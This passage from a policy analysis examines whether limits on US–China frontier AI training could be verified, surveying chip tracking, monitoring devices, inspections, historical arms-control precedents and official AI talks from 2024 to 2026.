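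Cryptography could in principle make the neutral building unnecessary. Some techniques let a developer run an agreed program on private data and prove to an outsider that the result is correct, without revealing anything else. An article in Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use them to check each other's compliance with a treaty. These techniques are not ready for large models. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, describes current proof systems as costly and hard to deploy at scale, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some of them work only for tiny models.

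#### Monitoring devices

The remaining technical methods use hardware, some of it inside the AI chip, that monitors the computation as it happens. Leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can keep data secret from the chip's owner and confirm which program is running. Baker and colleagues think functions built into the chip could eventually give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, but pose severe security problems, including the question of how far a government could trust a rival's chip supplier. Existing chips without good enough security might have to be replaced.

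Other devices attach to existing equipment. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, so inspectors can compare it with the work that was declared. A power meter records how hard the chips are working, which helps inspectors check those declarations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify the type of work if a determined state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about a secure processor beside each AI chip that can save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with.

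The published estimates of how long all this would take differ considerably:

- In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most other methods needed years of research.
- In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. New features inside the chip would take several years, because companies would also have to manufacture the new chips and install enough of them to matter.
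- Also in July 2025, Baker and colleagues gave no date, but they warned that a government could probably get around both kinds of device until researchers made substantial progress.

According to IFP, no verification technology was mature by August 2026. The shorter estimates may still have been right, because they assumed a serious effort, and even optimistic counts put barely 50 people in the field. Trials had begun, but on systems far smaller than the data centres a treaty would cover. Amodo was building a pilot that used network taps and repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing was testing verification methods on H100 servers, with a government-funded team trying to defeat them.

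### Asking the people who work there

A large secret project needs staff, any of whom could reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three of which use devices such as features inside chips, network taps, and power meters or other sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and ordinary intelligence work. These methods need little preparation, and governments have used all of them before, so negotiators could have included them in an agreement in 2023.

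How well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work is much less certain. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and an interview depends on how well the person being interviewed can lie. An employee in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk by speaking to foreign inspectors, and Baker and colleagues discuss how a treaty might protect whistleblowers from their own state. Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them, but could provide a useful second check.

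The small number of people with the skills to advance frontier AI would help inspectors. MIRI's researchers estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Inspectors could interview a good share of them, and intelligence agencies could notice if many of the best-known ones stopped publishing or changed jobs at the same time.

### What could negotiators have relied on, and when?

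In 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities called for work on making claims about AI development verifiable. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Koopmanschap and Barten credit the paper with several of the main ideas, including tracking chips from the factory and re-running declared work. A negotiator in 2023 would therefore have had an outline of a technical system but no system ready to install, and would have had to rely on satellites, sales records, spies and inspectors.

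The position was similar in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, published that August by Akash Wasil and colleagues, described methods including satellite images, power monitoring, financial intelligence, a registry of chip locations, whistleblowers, and inspections of data centres and chip factories. It left tamper-proof hardware that protects privacy to future research. In November, the month Biden and Xi agreed their statement on nuclear weapons, Scher and Thiergart's report concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to very soon, but only with strong political will and extensive access to each other's facilities.

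The 2025 reports seem to contradict each other. Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them at once, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | In July 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
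| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training falls under the fourth row, so in their view it could not have been verified in 2025. Yet four months later, MIRI's researchers wrote that their treaty would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it at once. Aaron Scher worked on both documents, so the difference was not a dispute between opposing groups.

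Harack and colleagues and MIRI reached different answers because they made different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a worst case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, a treaty may have to cover that work, and verification must not expose it. MIRI's draft puts foreign inspectors next to the chips and lists the leak of sensitive information among its drawbacks. In 2025, a cap could be verified with that much access, at least at declared sites, but nobody had a tool that worked without it. In August 2026, IFP similarly wrote that a reliable agreement made at that point would probably depend on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

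Verifying limits on AI development involves a trade-off between transparency and security. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor might ask for to check a single declared training run, including the number of chips, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, and the training work itself. A rival could use the same information to learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power and which sites support its armed forces. Daley also points out that engineers can estimate the chance that a scheme would miss a violation of a given size, but governments have to decide what counts as adequate verification, including how large a violation they could tolerate and how quickly they need to know about it.

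*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) is the most recent survey of the subject and has both Chinese and Western authors. It divides the methods into "oversight-based", "proof-based" and "infrastructure-based" approaches. These categories roughly fit the methods described above, which rely respectively on inspections and interviews, on records and cryptography, and on devices in or around the chips. Shih and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary and say that they vary in maturity. They write that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussion with the relevant authorities and companies. One co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had earlier warned about the rhetoric of an AI race, so at least one leading critic of that rhetoric also takes the problem of verification seriously.

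Most of these assessments come from people who want agreements to be possible, some of whom build the verification tools, so the assessments may be too optimistic. No state is yet publicly known to have seriously tried to defeat any of these systems.

### How long would a cap have kept its value?

Even a perfectly verified cap would limit only the size of training runs, and the link between size and danger is weakening.

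Better algorithms are the main reason a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective over time. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, developers could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using only about 4 × 10^22. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 chips without supervision. At the start, those chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Three years later, they could produce an equally capable model in a little over two months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven.

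MIRI's researchers conclude that the treaty would also have to restrict research on algorithms. This is much harder to verify than a cap on training, because people can develop new algorithms without a large data centre. The researchers would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on inspectors who look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Others will think the harm to science too great. But without such a restriction, governments would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved, and each reduction would extend it to smaller sites that are harder to detect.

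Three other developments cause trouble for a cap:

- Developers can now spread one training run over several distant sites. Inspectors then have to add up the work of many data centres, and cannot safely ignore the smaller ones.
- Some models become more capable when they spend longer on each answer, which requires no new training run. Daley therefore calls training compute a defensible thing to monitor for now, but not a permanent one.
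- A trained model is a file, and a cap on training does nothing about copies of it. IFP says that well-resourced states can currently steal models from AI companies.

Copying also gives inspectors less time to catch a violation. Daley argues that once a developer has finished and copied a forbidden model, inspectors can still learn that it exists, but too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. Checking saved records every few months could therefore be too slow, and devices that would monitor training as it happens are among the least developed verification tools.

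A cap agreed in 2024 could still have been useful for several years, and nuclear treaties have needed revision too. But the two governments would have known that they were making concessions for a temporary limit.

### Are other promises easier to check?

Some are, although it often depends on what exactly a country has promised.

The easiest promise to check is that companies will publish their safety policies, because anyone can see whether a document exists. But publication doesn't show whether a company follows its policy. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems. It adds that such reports do not replace outside checks.

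Safety testing is somewhere in between. Suppose both countries promise to test every frontier model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. To confirm this, an outsider has to know that the developer tested the same model it later used, that nobody tampered with the test, and that the test measures the danger well. Scher and Thiergart expected basic tools for checking the first two fairly soon. A protected area of a chip can confirm that the model in the test is identical to the one in use, without revealing it to the tester. They were less hopeful about the third, because the science of testing AI is young. Outsiders can also question a public chatbot themselves, but as Baker and colleagues point out, this would miss any model that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

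Some people in China are also interested in this sort of checking. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for rigorous tests before release and for records of a model's actions that nobody can secretly alter. Dong also argues that the developer should not be the only one holding these records. These proposals concern model safety and would not limit how much computing power China uses to train a model.

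A promise to announce large training runs in advance would need much the same monitoring as a cap. Daley uses it as a test case because both countries could keep developing AI under such a promise, so each would lose less if the other cheated. They might therefore accept more uncertainty about whether the other was complying.

The final proposal is to limit the power capacity of new data centres. If satellites can find a 10-megawatt site, they can find a 1,000-megawatt one. To add one gigawatt in sites too small for satellites to detect reliably, a country would have to build more than 100 of them. The limit would not apply to existing data centres or stop their owners from replacing old chips with more efficient ones, but verifying it would not require knowing what any chip was computing.

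### Which limits were infeasible, undeveloped or checkable?

Some limits were infeasible in 2023 and remained so in 2026. Governments could not have reliably enforced a ban on thinking of better algorithms, or a computing cap so low that a small, undeclared group of chips could exceed it. No agreement could have guaranteed that every copy of a stolen model had been deleted. Detailed rules on the behaviour of AI weapons are also infeasible for the foreseeable future, since Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of serious work.

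A high cap on training runs would have left data centres otherwise free to do commercial and secret work, but nobody had built a verification system for it that either government could have used in a negotiation. Researchers had described most of the necessary parts by the end of 2024, and a few teams were testing small versions by the summer of 2026. Published estimates of development time range from several months for some devices to five years for a full system.

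Other limits could have been verified throughout. Both countries could have monitored a freeze on very large new data centres without on-site inspections. With inspectors on site, they could also have confirmed that declared chips had not been moved, were switched off, or had connections too slow for large-scale training. These inspectors could also have helped verify a high cap on training, although some risk of a large hidden site would have remained.

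## What happened in other fields when compliance could not be checked?

If a dispute over how to check compliance stopped the United States and China from agreeing to limit AI, the case should resemble earlier ones in which such a dispute clearly stopped a deal. The best-documented example is the attempt between 1958 and 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. But rivals have also signed many agreements with little or no means of checking compliance, and some of those worked.

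### The test-ban talks, 1958–1963

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, and the fallout frightened people around the world. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

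Underground tests were the main difficulty. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some ambiguous readings. The Soviet Union at first demanded an effective veto over inspections, then dropped that demand. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty, with a temporary halt to the smallest underground tests. They still had to settle how long the halt would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement that year disappeared.

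Over the next three years, the two sides took these positions on the number of inspections per year:

| | United States and Britain wanted | Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **August 1960** | 20 | 3 |
| **November 1961** | 12–20 | 0 |
| **December 1962** | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| **April 1963** | 7 | 2–3 |
| **July 1963** | 7 | 0 |

The Soviet figures for 1960 and 1961 come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. President John F. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, gives the American reduction from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that an American ambassador had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the ambassador had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev may therefore have thought that the Americans had raised their demand after he met it.

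By April 1963 the gap was down to four inspections a year, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. But Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the procedures, while the West wanted to settle most of the procedures first. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this "an impasse" in a joint letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

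The difference between three and seven inspections a year would have substantially changed the chance of catching a hidden test. American officials had arrived at 20 inspections by planning to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen sites at random, 20 inspections would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, seven a 31% chance, and three a 14% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites.

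Khrushchev objected that inspectors would be spies. He later wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the trade-off between transparency and security. He had some grounds for this fear, because President Dwight Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Kennedy promised not to use inspections to gather other information, but Khrushchev compared such assurances to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and not the bacon, as Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

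The United States and Britain had proposed two draft treaties in Geneva in August 1962, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Kennedy and Macmillan said in their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (1962) that countries could verify the narrower ban without on-site inspections. On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the Western envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, saw no point in arguing, and the envoys immediately said they would accept the narrower ban, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The negotiators finished the text in ten days.

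Negotiations that fail because of verification can therefore leave a lot of evidence. This case produced draft treaties, a technical conference, competing numbers that changed over time, and finally a smaller agreement that covered what each side could monitor from outside.

### Would better monitoring have produced a full ban?

An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) attributes the failure to agree on a full nuclear test ban in 1963 to differences over how to verify it. There are good reasons to think that other factors also contributed.

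The difficulty of verification explains why the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, but not why the two sides took four years to agree on it. The United States suggested a ban that excluded underground tests in 1959, and again in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the middle of 1963. By that July, relations had improved and Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty that most countries would join and China would refuse, isolating Beijing.

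A full ban also faced strong opposition in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing in all environments would keep America ahead. Kennedy won their support for the limited treaty partly by promising vigorous underground testing, which a full ban would have ruled out. Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections, a full ban might have failed in the Senate.

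The best evidence comes from 1965, when detection had improved so much that three inspections a year could do the work that had needed seven in 1963, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Khrushchev had once offered three, but Moscow had withdrawn the offer. When the United States said that April that it was willing to re-examine its demands, the Soviet representative refused technical talks and claimed that the obstacles were political, not scientific. The Joint Chiefs argued that a few inspections would hardly matter anyway, because the United States would not notice secret tests and so would have no reason to ask for an inspection.

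In this case better verification did not lead to a better result, although it later did with long-range missiles. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force. The dispute over inspections was real and may have been decisive in the spring of 1963, but solving it two years later was not enough to produce a comprehensive ban.

### A costly promise that held for almost three years

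While these talks dragged on, the three governments were keeping a promise to stop testing, though they could only partly check each other's compliance. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop if the others did. All three carried out a rush of final tests, then stopped that autumn and began to negotiate.

The halt in nuclear testing had no inspection system, and the instruments of the time could easily have missed a small underground explosion. The American and Soviet armed forces both wanted to resume testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that the halt nevertheless lasted nearly three years, across two American presidencies. It ended in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union openly began testing again.

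The halt in nuclear testing is probably the strongest historical evidence against the view that difficult verification prevents agreements. Both sides gave up something they valued without good evidence that the other was complying. However, the halt was temporary, either side could end it within months, and any large test in the atmosphere would have been obvious. The way it ended also made similar promises harder to obtain, because the Soviet Union had prepared its new series of tests during the negotiations. For years afterwards, the United States refused to halt underground tests without a formal agreement.

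### Measures that left nothing for inspectors to do

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Operators on each side sent regular test messages, so both governments knew that it worked. The two governments used the link during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when each needed to explain what its forces in the Mediterranean were doing, and again in later crises.

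The two governments agreed on this hotline during the same months that they failed to agree on four inspections a year. They had nothing to gain by cheating, because a government that sends misleading messages in a nuclear crisis also endangers itself.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was slightly more demanding. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep their distance and banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. It did not provide for inspections, but compliance was easy to check because a ship's crew can see whether another ship is aiming its guns at them. The navies exchanged complaints through their attachés and met every year to review them.

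Serious incidents became less common after the agreement, and the annual meetings continued through the worst years of the 1980s. Relations between the two countries were improving when they signed it, so the agreement was not the only cause of the decline. It also did not prevent every collision. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Even so, the agreement gives some support to Vaynman and Volpe's advice that states should regulate behaviour when they cannot inspect capabilities.

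### Giving up weapons without inspectors

#### Biological weapons

Countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they had. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

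The United States could accept such weak terms because it no longer wanted the weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced them in November 1969, before negotiators drafted the treaty. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, describe the review that led to Nixon's decision. His scientific advisers found that germs acted slowly, kept badly in storage and had unpredictable effects. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", since America had nuclear weapons. Iklé stressed in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the treaty was consistent with what the United States had already decided to do.

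American officials knew they would have trouble detecting cheating. A policy paper on chemical weapons published by the U.S. Department of State calls the convention's verification measures "minimal". It argues that the amount of verification a treaty needs should depend on how useful the weapons are and how much a violation would endanger the United States. By the same reasoning, a deal in Fearon's model needs less monitoring when cheating brings smaller gains.

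The assumption that the Soviet Union saw the gains in the same way was wrong. Before the convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union had begun a programme called FERMENT to develop weapons using genetic engineering, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth thirteen years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *Nuclear blindness* reports that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the weapons programme in 1993.

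Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to America in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that American scientists were continuing their work in secret. Inspections might have weakened that suspicion, although the Soviet leadership may have had other reasons to want the weapons.

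Governments did not add inspections even after the violation came to light. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol intended to strengthen the convention. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator told the other parties that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. This seems typical of the dead zone that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The United States has nevertheless stayed in the convention for more than fifty years. It did not resume making the weapons even after a large violation was proven, presumably because it still did not want them.

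#### Short-range nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives involved no treaty, inspections or exchange of data, but they led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 weapons from service. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, calls these the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals up to that time.

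Both governments had reasons of their own to make the cuts:

- A failed coup in Moscow that August had made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and Bush wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to gather them in.
- A study for the American Joint Chiefs had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and more accurate conventional weapons could do most of their work.
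- A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles during a deepening economic crisis.

Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament and arms control specialist, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway. If so, the initiatives mainly sped up and publicised decisions that both sides would have made eventually.

Without verification, outsiders still cannot work out how many weapons Moscow destroyed, because estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 21,700. In 2005, American officials complained that Russia had not reported what had happened to several types of weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017). Those doubts caused friction but did not lead the United States to bring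 its own weapons back.

Rivals do not always reciprocate unilateral restraint. When Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in 1985 and invited the United States to join him, American officials dismissed it as a "grandstand call", partly because he announced it publicly a day after writing to President Ronald Reagan. In 1991, Bush briefed and telephoned Gorbachev before going on television, and relations were much warmer by then. Bidgood and Revill suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when it is at a similar stage of military modernization. In 1991 both sides had largely finished building up their forces. The United States and China are both still building up in AI, so by this reasoning a unilateral pause by either would be less likely to succeed.

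### Promises between the United States and China

#### Nuclear targeting

In June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that their countries would no longer target strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither could check whether the other complied, because nobody outside a country's command system can see where its missiles are aimed. The promise also placed almost no constraint on them, since crews could reload the old targets within minutes. The two governments repeated the pledge in 2009. There is no public evidence that either has broken it, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could show a violation.

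China had wanted both countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States refused because the promise would have constrained American strategy. They agreed instead to the targeting pledge, which constrained neither side. The pledge set a precedent for the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which also required neither country to change much.

#### Military telephone lines

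The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a hotline between their leaders and to hold regular talks on safety at sea. In 2008 they added a hotline between their defence ministries. These measures needed no verification, but China has repeatedly declined to use them when the United States most wanted to talk.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the damaged American plane landed in China. American diplomats then spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials who did not take their calls. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks, including those on safety at sea. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with the Chinese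 defence minister. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The two presidents agreed to restore military communications in November 2023.

Difficulty of verification cannot explain any of this. Beijing has withheld military contact in protest, whereas Washington sees contact as most useful when relations are bad. Chinese analysts also argue that reliable crisis communications would make the United States more willing to operate close to China's coast. A crisis channel can therefore fail for political reasons even if both sides have agreed to it. This doesn't show that talk of a race was to blame, because the immediate causes were a collision, a visit to Taiwan and a balloon. But it means that the announcement of a new channel, such as the one for AI incidents, is poor evidence that anyone will answer it in a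 crisis.

#### Commercial cyber theft

The 2015 US–China pledge against stealing trade secrets by computer is more relevant to AI, because cheating was profitable and at least one side thought the other had been stealing secrets for years. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft to benefit its own companies. They did not ban spying for national security. They set up a hotline for complaints and regular meetings between ministers, but no inspections.

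Checking was possible to some extent, because the victims of hacking have the evidence. Companies and the security firms they hire can examine an attack and often work out who was behind it. One firm, FireEye, reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by the 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90% in two years. That is an unusually large measured drop for an agreement without inspectors.

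But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye pointed to several other possible causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting military corruption, which left officers less freedom to hack for private clients. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before the summit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. The attackers may also have become more skilful and harder to detect, in which case the real fall was smaller than the measured one. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers tried to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the pledge.

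American officials did not think the improvement lasted. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with running a long campaign against technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

The pledge probably had some effect, but much of it seems to have come from the threat of sanctions. American officials could see enough of the Chinese hacking to make the threat credible, even without being able to prove every case. Deals in Fearon's game depend on the same kind of threat. The pledge's strength therefore depended on Washington's willingness to punish violations, and by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, which left Beijing with less to lose.

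### What do the unverified agreements have in common?

These cases give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. Rivals have signed agreements that they could not verify, and the Soviet Union violated one of them on a very large scale.

The percentage of arms control agreements that contain verification provisions would be a misleading measure of how much verification matters. Governments tend to leave out verification when they think they can do without it, so a high proportion of unverified agreements would not show that verification is unimportant for the rest. The percentage would also depend on whether one counted informal arrangements such as the 1991 initiatives, which the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) treats as a product of arms control alongside formal treaties. Both problems would remain with the dataset that Kreps compiled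 in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers the agreements that governments have proposed since 1945, with their dates of signature and entry into force. Because it includes proposals, however, it can cover agreements that a dispute over verification prevented, which a list of signed treaties leaves out.

What each government had to give up is more informative. The hotline and the targeting pledge required almost no sacrifice. The United States did not want biological weapons, and neither superpower had much further use for nuclear artillery shells. The worst failure of an unverified agreement came when one party still wanted the weapons that the other had given up. If governments see frontier AI as a source of great power, a limit on its development looks more like the full test ban than like the promises that required little sacrifice.

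The halt to nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is the main exception, and it suggests that rivals may accept a burdensome limit without good verification if it is short and they can resume quickly. An AI pause of a few months might be comparable, but a permanent cap would not be.

When Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on inspections, they banned only the nuclear tests that each side could monitor for itself and left out those that were hard to detect. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it pushed testing underground, where it continued for three decades, and weakened public pressure for a full ban. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on very large new data centres, which would have similar weaknesses. It could, for example, lead developers to put more effort into efficient chips and algorithms.

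## Did official US–China talks on AI stall over verification?

The dispute over verification that blocked a full nuclear test ban produced draft treaties and competing proposals for how many inspections to allow. If verification also blocked a limit on AI development, the official meetings between the United States and China should have left similar evidence, such as a demand for inspectors or a refusal to admit them. The two governments discussed AI at at least six official meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. There is no public sign that either government proposed such a limit at these meetings, or that they argued about how to monitor one.

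### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry both have arms-control departments, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government put its arms controllers in charge.

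Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they were not seeking specific results and would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology exports. Afterwards, Washington said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. Beijing also described a general exchange of views, and said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government mentioned limits on training or any way to check them.

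Officials discussed a second round when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, but it never took place. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva talks to the change of administration in January 2025. It argues that the talks were vulnerable because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. The talks lasted a single day and stayed general, so they probably never reached a dispute over monitoring.

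In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In May, an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the Biden–Xi meeting, so there is no doubt about what they agreed. They did not set up any process to develop it further.

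### A year without talks

The Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department both ended after the change of president. The two countries fought a trade war for much of 2025. In July the Trump administration published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*, and three days later China released its own plan for global AI governance. Trump and Xi met only once that year, at an air base near Busan in South Korea on 30 October. Xi named AI as one of several areas for cooperation, according to the Chinese account, but the two countries announced no agreement on it.

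The framing of AI as a race explains this period better than the difficulty of verification does, because Washington was openly trying to win and the two sides held no AI talks in which monitoring could have been an obstacle. But the trade war and the loss of the officials who had run the Geneva talks might have prevented further talks even if nobody had described AI as a race.

### Beijing, May 2026

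Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When one asked which guardrails, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). TNW noted that the visit did not produce the signed text on AI that observers were waiting for.

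On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no parallel statement, which Asia Society saw as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for the talks. The governments also gave different accounts of the visit. In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu writes that Washington publicized deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that they meant different things by "stability".

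Different people led the new dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner cited a Reuters report that it would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators on both sides had taken over the subject because they already met often and had a fairly stable channel, and they would probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of AI models. This arrangement tied AI to a part of the relationship that was working, but it also made people who dealt mainly with tariffs responsible for the subject.

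According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

### Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security, and he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed AI issues. China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue within the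 two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Bessent's remark about transparency is the closest any American official is publicly known to have come to asking for verification. But a notification mechanism does not provide verification, because each government decides what to report and the other has no right to check it.

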